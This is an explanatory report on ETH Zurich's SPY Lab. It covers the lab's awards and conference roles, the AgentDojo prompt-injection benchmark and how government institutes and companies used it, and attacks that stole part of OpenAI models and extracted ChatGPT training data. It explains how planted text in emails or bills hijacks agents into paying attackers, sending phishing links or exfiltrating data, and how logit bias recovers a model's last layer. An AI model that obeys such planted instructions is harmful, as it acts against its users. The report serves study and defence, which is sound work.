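# SPY Lab at ETH Zurich: its standing and influence in AI security and AI safety

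## The lab, its prizes and its part in conferences

The Secure and Private AI Lab, or SPY Lab, is a research group at ETH Zurich, a public technical university in Switzerland. Florian Tramèr has led it since he joined ETH as an assistant professor of computer science in 2022. Before that, he completed a doctorate at Stanford and spent a year as visiting faculty at Google Brain. His CV of January 2026 lists one postdoctoral researcher and eight doctoral students in the group, one of whom had already left for the AI company Anthropic. The lab studies the security and privacy of machine learning systems. It says it usually designs attacks that probe a system's worst-case performance, with the aim of making the system safer.

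This kind of work is called adversarial machine learning. It studies how machine learning systems behave when someone tries to make them fail, and how to defend them. Ordinary testing measures how well a model does on average. A spam filter that catches 99% of ordinary spam passes such a test, but a spammer only has to find one wording that the filter misses and send it a million times.

Two attacks come up repeatedly in the lab's papers. In data poisoning, an attacker tries to change a model's behavior by planting material in its training data, for instance on web pages that a developer will later collect. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that a model already in use will read, such as an email or a web page, to make it do something its user did not ask for. The danger is greatest with AI agents, language models that use tools such as email or a browser to carry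 out tasks, because they can act on what they read.

### How the field hands out recognition

Computer scientists publish mostly at conferences. Tramèr's CV has 68 entries under conference proceedings and four under journals. Volunteer reviewers score each submission, area chairs oversee the reviewers and recommend whether to accept it, and program chairs make the final decision.

Prizes come out of the same process. In 2023 the organisers of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the largest in the field, drew up a list of 32 candidates based on high review scores and committee members' suggestions, according to ICML's *Outstanding Paper Awards*. A smaller committee then picked six for clarity, insight, creativity and potential for lasting impact. For its latest round, ICML (2026) says it shortlisted 22 papers, set no quota of winners, and asked committee members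 with a conflict of interest to stay out of the decision. A best-paper prize therefore shows what a few well-informed people thought of a paper soon after it was written, but not whether anyone went on to use the result.

These are the main prizes since Tramèr came to ETH. In the last column, "lab members" means the people the CV lists in the group.

| Year | Prize | Subject of the paper | Lab members among the authors |
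|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Best paper, NeurIPS workshop on machine learning safety | An image generator's safety filter | Rando, Paleka and Tramèr, of 5 |
| 2023 | Distinguished paper, USENIX Security | Auditing differential privacy | Tramèr, of 8 |
| 2024 | Best paper runner-up, SaTML | Evading classifiers at realistic cost | Debenedetti and Tramèr, of 3 |
| 2024 | Best paper, ICML | Private learning with public pretraining | Tramèr, of 3 |
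| 2024 | Best paper, ICML | Model stealing | Paleka and Tramèr, of 13 |
| 2024 | Best paper, NeurIPS SoLaR workshop | Making models unlearn | Rando and Tramèr, of 6 |
| 2025 | First prize, SafeBench competition | AgentDojo, a test environment for agents | Debenedetti, Zhang and Tramèr, of 6 |
| 2025 | Best paper, Deep Learning and Security Workshop | Detecting training data in sequence models | Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, of 4 |
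| 2026 | Test of Time, USENIX Security | Model stealing (a paper of 2016) | Tramèr, of 5, before the lab existed |

Nicholas Carlini, who is not listed in the last column, co-authored all four papers that won prizes at full conferences in 2023 and 2024. He worked at Google and Google DeepMind in these years. He did not co-author AgentDojo or any of the workshop winners. The most prestigious prizes therefore recognise Tramèr's long collaboration with researchers at Google at least as much as they recognise the Zurich group. The workshop prizes and SafeBench are better evidence of what the lab does on its own.

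### Checking a promise of privacy

The USENIX Security paper has the closest ties to Google, as seven of its eight authors worked there or at DeepMind. Tramèr began working on the subject with four of these authors in early 2022, while still a visitor at Google Brain.

It concerns differential privacy, a mathematical promise that the output of a procedure will reveal little about any one person's data. Take two datasets D and D′ that differ in a single record. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outcomes,

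Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

A small ε means a strong privacy guarantee. At ε = 1, adding one person's record can make any outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from a tiny allowance for failure, δ. Developers usually provide this guarantee by changing the training algorithm so that each step caps the influence of every example and then adds random noise. Mistakes in the capping or the noise are common and hard to spot because a model with such a bug still works well.

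Auditors look for these bugs by attacking the procedure. They train models with and without a chosen record, then try to guess from each model whether the record was there. Suppose they detect the record in 90% of the models trained with it and wrongly report it in 5% of those trained without it. Ignoring δ, e^ε must then be at least 0.90/0.05 = 18, so ε is at least about 2.9 and the code does not meet a claimed guarantee of ε = 1.

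Statistical confidence was hard to achieve because δ concerns very rare outcomes. Earlier auditors had to train thousands or even millions of models to observe any, and their estimates came close to the theoretical guarantee only on contrived datasets. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) reduced the number of training runs to two. Earlier audits had treated the training procedure as a black box, even though the kind of noise it added was known. If you know that measurements follow a bell curve, you can estimate its centre and width from a few of them, then calculate how often extreme values occur without observing any.

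With this method, the measured leakage nearly matched the theoretical limit on ordinary datasets too, which is evidence against an older suspicion that the theory was too pessimistic. The method also caught bugs that earlier audits had missed. It requires an auditor who can watch every update during training, such as a company checking its own code or a participant in federated learning, where many parties train a model together. An outsider with only the finished model can't use it.

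### What counts as private

The position paper that won at ICML in 2024 starts from the point that a model can pass such an audit and still recite a stranger's phone number. It was one of ten best papers that year, according to AIhub's *Congratulations to the #ICML2024 award winners* (2024). Its three authors came from ETH, the University of Waterloo and Google DeepMind. They listed themselves in reverse alphabetical order, so Tramèr's name coming first doesn't indicate who contributed most.

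*Position* (Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini, 2022) challenges a method that had made private learning look almost solved. The method is to train a model on a very large set of web data without privacy, then adapt it to the sensitive data with differential privacy. On ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, differentially private training from scratch reached about 39% accuracy under a fairly weak guarantee (ε = 8), against at least 86.7% for the best model trained on the same images without privacy. After pretraining on four billion web images, accuracy rose to 86.8% under a stronger guarantee (ε = 1).

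Their main objection is to calling the result "privacy-preserving", because the guarantee protects the data used for adaptation but not the web data. They imagine a company that adapts GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, to its customers' chat messages with a strong privacy guarantee. A man they call Peter W. types his name, and the model fills in his phone number. The company can truthfully reply that its guarantee held, because the number came from the web. Although the company is invented, Peter W. is real, and GPT-2 did output his number, which he had once posted with some technical documents. They argue that if people see "private" models leak data like this, the public may stop trusting differential privacy even where it does protect everyone, as in a census.

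The authors argue that training on data already online can do further harm, because a model can carry a detail into settings where nobody would otherwise have come across it. They compare this to doxing, where someone gathers scattered facts about a person and posts them in one place. They also doubt that explaining the guarantee better to the public would solve the problem, since people already struggle with differential privacy when there is only one class of data to think about.

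The complaint about the label seems right if "public" means that the data's owner meant it for this use, rather than that anyone can reach it. Even so, the recipe does protect the chat messages in the example, and a company could accept the whole argument and change only its advertising. The authors want more than that and suggest pretraining on curated data or data used with consent, though they leave open whether this would work as well.

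They also doubt that the reported progress is progress in *private* learning. A common test adapts a model pretrained on ImageNet to CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, all of which are already in ImageNet. CLIP, another OpenAI model, gets 96.2% on CIFAR-10 without using any of its training pictures, which is perfect privacy by definition. Real private data, such as medical records, may look nothing like data from the web. Two of the papers they criticise are Tramèr's own, one from 2021 and one from 2022. Later evidence partly weakens the criticism. In the published version, Tramèr and colleagues cite a study in which the recipe came close to the best non-private results on medical datasets, although the study didn't compare it with private training from scratch.

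The remaining worry is that the recipe works best with models too big for a phone or laptop, so users must send their own data to a company's servers. This gives the people in the training set more privacy but the users less. Of the paper's concerns, this is the most likely to change with technology, and the paper notes that interest in small, capable models surged after its first draft.

### The other winners

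The second ICML prize went to work on model stealing, which means recovering a model's hidden parameters, or a close copy of the model, from its answers to queries. Carlini is the first author, Daniel Paleka of the lab is second, and Tramèr is last.

In the SaTML runner-up, Edoardo Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr questioned how researchers measure whether an attack is practical. To slip something past a filter, an attacker can send it many slightly different versions and watch which get through. Earlier work counted all these queries equally. But a filter for malware or abusive content may suspend an account that keeps sending bad material, so flagged queries hurt the attacker far more than the rest. Judged by the number of flagged queries, existing attacks looked much less practical. The three researchers designed attacks that triggered fewer flags but often needed many more queries overall.

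The workshop winners are closer to the lab's own work. Javier Rando, Paleka and three co-authors examined the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, and found that it tried to block sexual images but ignored violence and gore. The SoLaR winner showed that dangerous knowledge remained in a language model after unlearning, a family of methods meant to delete it. The 2025 workshop paper improved a standard test of whether a given text was in a model's training data by accounting for how each word depends on the ones before it. Workshops are smaller and less selective than the conferences that host them, so these prizes mean less than their number might suggest. Tramèr's CV lists no best-paper prize from a main conference in 2025, but it does list three papers that ICML or ICLR, another large machine learning conference, chose for oral presentation that year.

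USENIX Security's Test of Time Award goes to papers at least ten years old, usually one security paper a year. The steering committees and past program chairs of USENIX, the association that runs the conference, choose the winners. The August 2026 award went to *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), an early demonstration of model stealing against commercial services. In the University of Toronto's *Thomas Ristenpart receives USENIX Security Test of Time Award*, co-author Ristenpart credits the paper's influence to ten years of later work on deploying AI systems securely. This award is the best evidence of lasting influence among the prizes here, but none of the credit belongs to the lab, because Tramèr was then at EPFL, the other Swiss federal technical university, and the other four authors were in the United States.

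### Reviewing, chairing and SaTML

Tramèr has also judged papers as an area chair at NeurIPS since 2023, ICLR since 2024 and ICML since 2025. These conferences need many area chairs, so the role mainly shows that a researcher is established.

Tramèr's roles at security conferences are more telling. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, which has run since 1980, is one of the field's leading conferences. He served on its program committee from 2022 to 2025 and is listed as one of its associate chairs for 2026, a much smaller group. He has reviewed for USENIX Security since 2021, before he had a lab. From 2022 to 2024 he chaired AISec, a long-running workshop on AI and security. In 2024 he also chaired the Caspar Bowden Award for privacy research. He had been runner-up for it the year before, with a paper from before his time at ETH.

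SaTML, the IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning, is a dedicated venue for this research, which is otherwise spread across security and machine learning conferences. The lab did not start SaTML. Papernot (2022) posted the first call for papers, with himself and Patrick McDaniel as program committee co-chairs and the aim of building "a unified, coherent scientific community". The IEEE call for the 2026 meeting in Munich covers attacks and defences as well as verification, privacy, fairness and interpretability. Tramèr sat on the program committee in 2023 and 2024, has four papers in the proceedings from 2024 to 2026, and has announced that he is co-chairing the 2027 edition with Fabio Pierazzi.

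The field is small. Papernot and McDaniel wrote a well-known paper with Tramèr in 2018, and Papernot was a program chair of the 2026 symposium at which Tramèr was an associate chair. Such overlaps are not improper and are hard to avoid in a young specialty, but they mean that these appointments are not independent endorsements, and adding them up would overstate what they show.

The lab's most visible contribution to SaTML was a competition in 2024. Debenedetti, Rando and Paleka share first authorship of the paper about it, which NeurIPS selected as a spotlight. The organisers put a secret string into a language model's instructions. In the first phase, teams built defences to stop the model from revealing it. In the second, teams tried to extract the secrets behind one another's defences, and the organisers kept more than 137,000 of the conversations for other researchers to study. Every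 defence failed at least once. A single leak is enough to expose a secret, so it is right to count any failure, even though a defence that fails once in thousands of attempts is much better than one that fails on the first.

In 2026 Tramèr and others also launched the Real World AI Security conference, for work on AI and security that has practical effects. It met at Stanford from June 23 to 25. Tramèr gave a keynote, and members of the lab were among the speakers and session chairs.

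## How governments and companies test AI agents with AgentDojo

Government institutes in the United States and Britain have extended AgentDojo and used it to attack a model, and the AI company xAI has published scores from it. SPY Lab built it in 2024 with Invariant Labs, a company that works on agent security, and it won the lab a prize. All six authors were at ETH, and three of them were also at Invariant Labs.

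### How a test runs

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures how useful an agent is and how well it resists prompt injection. It simulates four workplaces: an office with email, a calendar and a cloud drive; a team that chats on Slack; a travel agency; and a bank. Each contains made-up emails, files or transactions, which the agent reads and changes by calling tools. There are 74 tools in all, including one that opens an inbox and one that sends money.

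A user's task is an ordinary request, while an attacker's task is a harmful goal, such as obtaining a security code. The attacker can't speak to the agent directly, so the test puts the attacker's text where an outsider could plausibly write, such as in an incoming email. The researchers also recorded which tool calls are needed to solve each user's task correctly, so the test can place the attack in something the agent will have to read.

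When the agent has finished, a short program checks the final state of the workplace, and the agent's answer if the user asked a question. Many tests of language models use another model as the judge, but here text that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge as well. A program that looks for a payment in a list of transactions doesn't follow instructions hidden in the data. However, someone has to write every check by hand, which keeps the number of tasks small.

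The first version of AgentDojo had 97 user tasks and 27 attacker tasks. Pairing each user task with each attacker task in the same workplace gives 629 security cases (40×6 in the office, 21×5 on Slack, 20×7 in travel and 16×9 in the bank). Running all of them on GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model, cost about $35.

In one banking case, the user asks the agent to pay a bill saved as a file. An attacker tries to make the agent send as much money as possible to the attacker's account by planting text in the bill. The test first runs the request with a clean bill. If the agent pays it correctly, this counts towards *benign utility*, the share of user tasks that the agent solves when nobody attacks. The test then runs the request with the planted text, and the result counts towards two other measures. *Utility under attack* is the share of security cases in which the agent solves the user's task without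 harmful side effects. The *attack success rate* is the share in which the attacker achieves their goal.

| What the agent does with the planted text present | Adds to utility under attack | Adds to attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pays the bill and does nothing else | Yes | No |
| Pays the bill and also sends the attacker money | No | Yes |
| Only sends the attacker money | No | Yes |
| Gives up, or pays the wrong amount | No | No |

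GPT-4o solved 69% of the tasks when there was no attack. Under attack, it completed the user's task properly in 50% of cases and the attacker's in 47.7%. Cohere's Command R+ had an attack success rate of about 1%, but it solved only a quarter of the tasks even without an attack. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, and suggest that weak models often try to follow the attacker's instructions but fail to carry them out. An attack success rate therefore means little without a measure of how useful the model is.

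Defences need the same two checks. One defence in the paper was a detector that stopped the agent whenever a tool returned output that looked like an attack. It raised so many false alarms that the agent became much less useful. Another had the model choose its tools before reading any outside data, so an agent that had picked only the email reader could not be tricked into sending email. This cut the attack success rate to 7.5%. It can't help when the user's task and the attack need the same tools, as in 17% of the cases. The bank example is one of these, because paying a bill requires a tool for sending money.

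In April 2025 AgentDojo won one of three first prizes of $50,000 in SafeBench, a competition for tests that help to assess and reduce risks from AI. The competition received nearly a hundred submissions, according to *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring* (2025), the newsletter in which the nonprofit Center for AI Safety announced the winners. The judges considered how clearly a test assessed safety, how beneficial progress on it would be, and how easy it was to score. By then the US and British governments had already published work that used AgentDojo.

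### What the US and British institutes did with it

That work came out in January 2025. The US AI Safety Institute, part of the national standards agency NIST, led it in partnership with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) later that year. The US government calls the problem agent hijacking, meaning a prompt injection that makes an agent carry out an attacker's task. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes how the institutes tested agents running on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released in October 2024. It was one of the most resistant models to AgentDojo's existing attacks.

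CAISI's staff first spent several days on the environment itself. They fixed bugs and connected AgentDojo to Inspect, the UK AISI's software for running evaluations. They also added three kinds of harmful task that they considered a priority:

- running a program from an untrusted web address on the user's computer
- sending out the user's data in bulk
- emailing a personalised phishing link to everyone the user was due to meet

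The agent frequently carried out tasks of all three kinds. CAISI released its version of AgentDojo publicly. According to the government's catalogue entry for the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *AgentDojo-Inspect*, the institute removed some low-quality tasks, and most of its bug fixes, along with its new tasks on bulk data theft, were added to the ETH original.

Next, the two institutes held a red-teaming exercise, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. They developed new attacks against this model using a random subset of the user's tasks in the simulated office, then measured them on the remaining tasks to check that they worked beyond the examples used to develop them. The strongest older attack had succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one succeeded 81%. The new attacks also worked in the other three simulated workplaces, which they weren't designed for. The model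 was the same throughout, so the 11% reflected the weakness of the old attacks as much as the strength of the model.

CAISI also tested whether repeating an attack makes it more likely to succeed. A language model can respond differently to the same input, so an attack that fails once may work on another attempt. CAISI used five attacker's tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt at each task to 80% with 25 attempts.

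That rise is surprisingly small. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If the success rate had been 57% on every task, the attackers would have succeeded about 82% of the time within two attempts (1 − 0.43² ≈ 0.82) and practically 100% of the time long before the twenty-fifth. The chance of failing all 25 attempts would have been less than one in a billion.

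The explanation is that some tasks succeeded more often than others. If four of the five succeeded 71% of the time and the fifth never did, the average for one attempt would be 57%. After 25 attempts, the four would almost certainly have succeeded and the fifth still would not have, so the average would be 80%. CAISI's actual rates may not have followed this pattern, but any spread between tasks has the same effect, because the formula's curve flattens as *p* rises. This can also happen within one task, if an attack works alongside some of the user's requests and never alongside others.

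A company therefore can't judge from an average whether a persistent attacker will get in. An attacker who succeeds at a task 2% of the time has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in 25 independent attempts. The average also gives the harmless email the same weight as the ransom demand. CAISI advises looking at the results for each task as well as the average, which seems right and requires no extra tests.

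### One model, two scores

The UK AISI also includes AgentDojo in Inspect Evals, its public collection of tests, where anyone with access to a model can run it. The *AgentDojo* page there compares results from the Inspect Evals version with those on the original leaderboard, using the same attack and the same dated versions of two models.

| Model and measure | Original leaderboard | UK AISI's collection |
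|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, benign utility | 69.1% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o, utility under attack | 50.1% | 49.4% |
| GPT-4o, attack success rate | 47.7% | 31.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, benign utility | 88.7% | 83.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, utility under attack | 77.3% | 71.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, attack success rate | 7.3% | 8.5% |

GPT-4o was about equally useful in both versions, but the success rate of attacks on it was 16 points lower in the British one. That difference is too large to be chance, given the stated margin of 1.5 points.

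The most likely cause is a change in the tasks. The simulated office now has 14 attacker tasks instead of six, which raises the number of security cases from 629 to 944. A rate of 31.4% would then mean about 296 successful attacks, almost the same as the 300 in the original. That would happen if nearly all the added attacks failed against GPT-4o and the old ones succeeded about as often as before. Some of the added tasks involve bulk data theft, which may have been too much work for GPT-4o to complete. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a more capable model, had a slightly higher attack success rate in the newer version, which fits this explanation. Still, the near match between 296 and 300 could be a coincidence, and only a breakdown by task would show whether it is.

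Another possible explanation is the software around the model. In the British version, Inspect runs the agent and handles its tool calls, and small differences in wording can change the score substantially. In the original paper, attacks that addressed GPT-4o by another model's name succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 46% when they used no name. There is no evidence that the British version made this mistake, but a detail like this can nearly halve the attack success rate without any change in the model's security. Two AgentDojo scores are comparable only if they come from the same version, attack and surrounding software.

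### What companies have reported

Among companies, xAI has the clearest public record of testing with AgentDojo. Its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports an attack success rate of 2%. xAI measured this with an added safeguard, a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request) that set out rules for refusing harmful requests and warned against manipulation. xAI also used AgentDojo for its *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025). Two months later, its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reported rates of 5% when the model reasoned before answering and 1% when it didn't.

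xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), published in April, reports an attack success rate of 33%, up from 2%. xAI doesn't explain the rise, and writes in the same section that its safety training greatly improves robustness. Grok 4.20 may be easier to hijack, or xAI may have tested it without the earlier safeguard, with a stronger attack or on a newer version of AgentDojo. The card doesn't include enough detail to tell which. For both Grok 4 and Grok 4.20, xAI published the attack success rate without either measure of usefulness. Given the two scores for GPT-4o, it would be rash to read the rise as a measured decline in security.

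Neither of xAI's two most recent model cards, *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (July 2026) and *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (August 2026), reports an AgentDojo score. Their sections on robustness cover jailbreaks (attempts by users to get forbidden answers out of a model) but not prompt injection. xAI thus stopped publishing AgentDojo results after its worst one, even as it advertised the new models for longer and more autonomous work. It may still run the test internally.

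Companies also use AgentDojo outside model cards. Researchers at Google DeepMind, working with members of the lab, used it to test a defence called CaMeL. Anthropic has published figures of the kind CAISI recommended, though nothing indicates that they come from AgentDojo. VentureBeat reports that the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 separates results by type of agent and number of attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

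CAISI has also tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek for hijacking. In *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, CAISI reports that these models were more easily tricked than leading US models into sending phishing emails, running malware and giving away login details. It doesn't name the test environment there, so this doesn't confirm that the tests used AgentDojo.

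### Do fixed attacks still tell anyone much?

The main criticism of tests like AgentDojo is that they use a fixed list of attacks, while real attackers adapt. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, write that "static benchmarks become obsolete quickly". Scores cluster near zero and no longer distinguish good models from better ones, even though people who invent new attacks still succeed. Developers can also train their models, deliberately or not, to resist a published attack without making them safer against any other.

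Their alternative was a three-week public competition in which 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. The security company Gray Swan ran it, and the UK AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta helped design the scenarios. These covered agents that write code or operate a computer screen as well as agents that call tools. In most scenarios, the attacker also had to keep the agent's final reply from revealing the attack. Participants hijacked every model at least once, with attack success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

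These percentages can't be compared with AgentDojo's higher figure of 47.7% for GPT-4o. The competition counted every attempt, including failed drafts that a participant was still improving, and usually required concealment as well as the harmful act. On the other hand, participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, advantages that real attackers seldom have. The organisers also switched off most models' step-by-step reasoning.

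The average success rate is misleading here too. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 in 37 scenarios. If they had spread these evenly and each attempt had the same 0.5% chance of success, the formula above predicts at least one success in about 80% of the scenarios. They succeeded in 13, or 35%. No attempt succeeded in most scenarios, but the model was much more vulnerable in a minority of them than the 0.5% average suggests.

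The researchers later replayed successful attacks against other models, which produced the most damaging result for AgentDojo. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models, while attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, a much less resistant model from Alibaba, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A strong model can therefore get a perfect score against weak attacks and still be vulnerable to better ones, as the US and British exercise had also found.

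Debenedetti and colleagues had already written in 2024 that a static test would be of limited use, and they built AgentDojo so that others could add tasks, defences and attacks. An attack is a small piece of code that takes the attacker's goal and returns the text to plant. CAISI's work shows that the design works as intended, since outsiders added new tasks within days and then raised the attack success rate sevenfold. Dziemian and colleagues mark AgentDojo as having no updates in a table comparing security tests. That is too harsh on the tasks, because the lab adopted several from the US government.

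The criticism is fairer when applied to the attacks. The UK AISI's public version includes only one attack, from 2024, and according to its page, the better ones from the joint exercise are not public. Secrecy is reasonable, because publishing them would help criminals and let developers train against the test. But the reply to the criticism then works much less well for someone reading a model card than for an institute with its own red team. If the test used the public attack, a high attack success rate is a real warning, while a low one mostly rules out the easiest failures.

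Running AgentDojo is still worth $35 because it uses the same cases each time, so developers can check whether a change to a model has made its results worse. A competition takes weeks and hundreds of people, so no developer can hold one after every change. Researchers also use AgentDojo to study testing itself. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tests 13 models from six providers in all four workplaces to see whether comparisons of their security still hold when the attack arrives by a different route. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) studies software-generated attacks, using a version of AgentDojo expanded to more than 900 cases.

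## Findings and defences that companies responded to

By early March 2024, Google and OpenAI had restricted how customers could query their language models, because researchers had used such queries to recover part of the models. This is stronger evidence of influence than a score in a model card, since each company limited a feature that some customers used. The attack came from an idea Tramèr had worked on eight years earlier, before he had a lab.

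### Model stealing, from 2016 to 2024

In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues set out to copy models that companies hosted online for customers to query. Someone with a copy could stop paying for predictions, or practise evading a spam filter without being noticed.

The simplest target was logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. With d features there are d weights and one constant β, so an attacker has d + 1 unknowns to find. The services returned the probability *p* itself along with the predicted label, and a little algebra turns it into a linear equation:

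ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + β.

For example, suppose a model has two features. The attacker sends (0, 0) and gets back 0.622. The left side is then 0.5, so β = 0.5. Sending (1, 0) returns 0.924, which gives 2.5, so the first weight is 2. Sending (0, 1) returns 0.378, which gives −0.5, so the second weight is −1. The attacker has recovered the whole model with three queries, and would need 101 for a model with a hundred features.

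The researchers tested this on models they had trained in their own accounts. Copying two logistic regressions at Amazon took 650 and 1,485 queries and less than three minutes each, and the copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. Copying decision trees at BigML took a different method and up to 4,013 queries. Returning only the label, without the probability, made the attacks slower but didn't stop them. The researchers told the affected companies about the attacks in February 2016, but that alone doesn't show that any of them changed anything.

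*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that this kind of attack can work on large language models when it targets only the last layer, which is linear. These models had seemed safe because they are much bigger than earlier targets and, as a whole, far from linear.

To choose its next token (a word or piece of a word), a model computes a list of *h* internal numbers. The last layer multiplies these by a fixed table, W, to give every token in the vocabulary a score. The vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens, while *h*, the hidden size, is typically a few thousand. Because the scores are computed from only *h* numbers, every list of scores is a mixture of the same *h* lists. An attacker can therefore find *h* by collecting score lists for many random inputs and counting how many are independent, meaning that none can be built from the others.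 The count rises with each new list until it reaches *h*, then stops. Rounding errors obscure this limit in practice, so the researchers looked for the point at which the remaining variation suddenly drops to almost nothing. On Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a hidden size of 2,048, they measured 2,047.

Commercial services didn't return full score lists. OpenAI's service returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but let customers add a bonus to any token's score. A big enough bonus pushes an unlikely token into the top five, where the attacker can read its value and subtract the bonus. Repeating this across the vocabulary recovers the full list.

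OpenAI gave permission for tests on five of its models and confirmed that the measured sizes were correct.

| OpenAI model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of the whole last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

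The recovered layer matches the real one only up to an unknown linear transformation, and the method can't reach the layer below because the step between them isn't linear. Carlini and colleagues say learning this layer has no immediate practical consequences. The hidden size hints at a model's total size, which OpenAI was keeping secret, but nobody could use it to run a copy of ChatGPT.

According to a companion web page, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), the researchers warned the companies in December 2023. Google changed its service after the standard 90 days, and OpenAI followed on March 3. Both limited queries that combine the bonus with log-probabilities. This makes the attack considerably more expensive but still possible, because the researchers had also found methods that don't use log-probabilities, the best of which needed about 15 times as many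 queries. Anthropic had nothing to fix because it had never offered the bonus.

This is the clearest case of companies changing a product after work that involved the lab, but the lab shares the credit with many others. Carlini led the work. He and most of his co-authors were at Google DeepMind, and one was at OpenAI, which must have made it easier to get both companies' attention. Another group independently found the same weakness at about the same time, so the companies would probably have had to deal with it soon anyway.

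### Training data that ChatGPT could reproduce

Researchers at Google also led the work on training data. It began with *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), the paper that recovered Peter W.'s phone number from GPT-2. Tramèr, then at Stanford, helped write the code that generated candidate text and checked whether it was real training data. The team confirmed about 600 memorised passages, a tiny fraction of GPT-2's training data.

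It wasn't clear whether the number was small because GPT-2 had memorised little or because checking by hand was slow. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues automated the check in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), counting a passage as memorised if at least 50 tokens in a row appeared word for word in the training data. They had found no accidental overlap longer than 25 tokens in news articles written after the training data was collected, and doubled that length to be safe. They generated a billion tokens from each of nine open models with public training data and found between several hundred thousand and almost three million distinct memorised sequences per model, which showed that the earlier attacks had worked much better than anyone had been able to verify.

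With the same method, only 0.02% of ChatGPT's output matched known web text, compared with about 0.85% for a closely related model without the chat training. The researchers then found an unusual type of request that made ChatGPT stop responding conversationally and produce text resembling its training material. This made it emit memorised text about 150 times as often. For $200, they recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. In a sample of 15,000 outputs, 16.9% contained personal details, such as phone numbers or email addresses, that also appeared in the web data.

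OpenAI doesn't publish its training data, so the researchers compared the output with nine terabytes of web text they had assembled. This method undercounts memorised text: when they searched the web by hand for 494 outputs, they found 150, but their collection contained only 70. Their estimate that an attacker with more money could extract about a gigabyte is much less reliable, because it assumes that ChatGPT's memorisation follows the same curve as a smaller open model's.

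*Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, the researchers' account for general readers, says that Nasr noticed the odd behaviour on July 11, 2023, and that the team realised what it meant on July 31. They sent OpenAI a draft on August 30 and published on November 28, 90 days later.

The evidence that OpenAI responded comes from outside the company. 404 Media's *Google Researchers’ Attack Convinces ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data* reports that, according to the researchers, OpenAI had patched the flaw, and that ChatGPT refused when the reporters tried the attack. Soon afterwards, 404 Media found that ChatGPT was flagging such requests as a violation of its terms of service. CPO Magazine noted that OpenAI had made no public statement. The fix may have been incomplete, since a test described in The Decoder's *Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data* suggests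 that the attack still worked on the version sold through Microsoft's cloud. OpenAI seems to have blocked this particular request, but there is no sign that it removed the memorised text.

The researchers had predicted this. They distinguish an exploit, one way of abusing a flaw, from the underlying vulnerability. Blocking one type of request is easy, but a model that has memorised its training data may still output it in response to another. A later version of the work, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), supports their view by describing two attacks that undo the chat training. The lab had a larger share in this version, with Rando as second author. Tramèr had been the only author from ETH in 2023.

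The underlying problem has also persisted in later models. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), led by a Stanford researcher, obtained text from copyrighted books from four commercial models in tests run in August and September 2025. The amount varied greatly between models. GPT-4.1 produced about 4% of one book before it refused to continue.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

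*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, an attempt by members of the lab and researchers at Google to build a defence that doesn't depend on a model recognising an attack. Debenedetti, the first author, listed both Google and ETH as affiliations. Tramèr was the last author, and the other eight were at Google or Google DeepMind.

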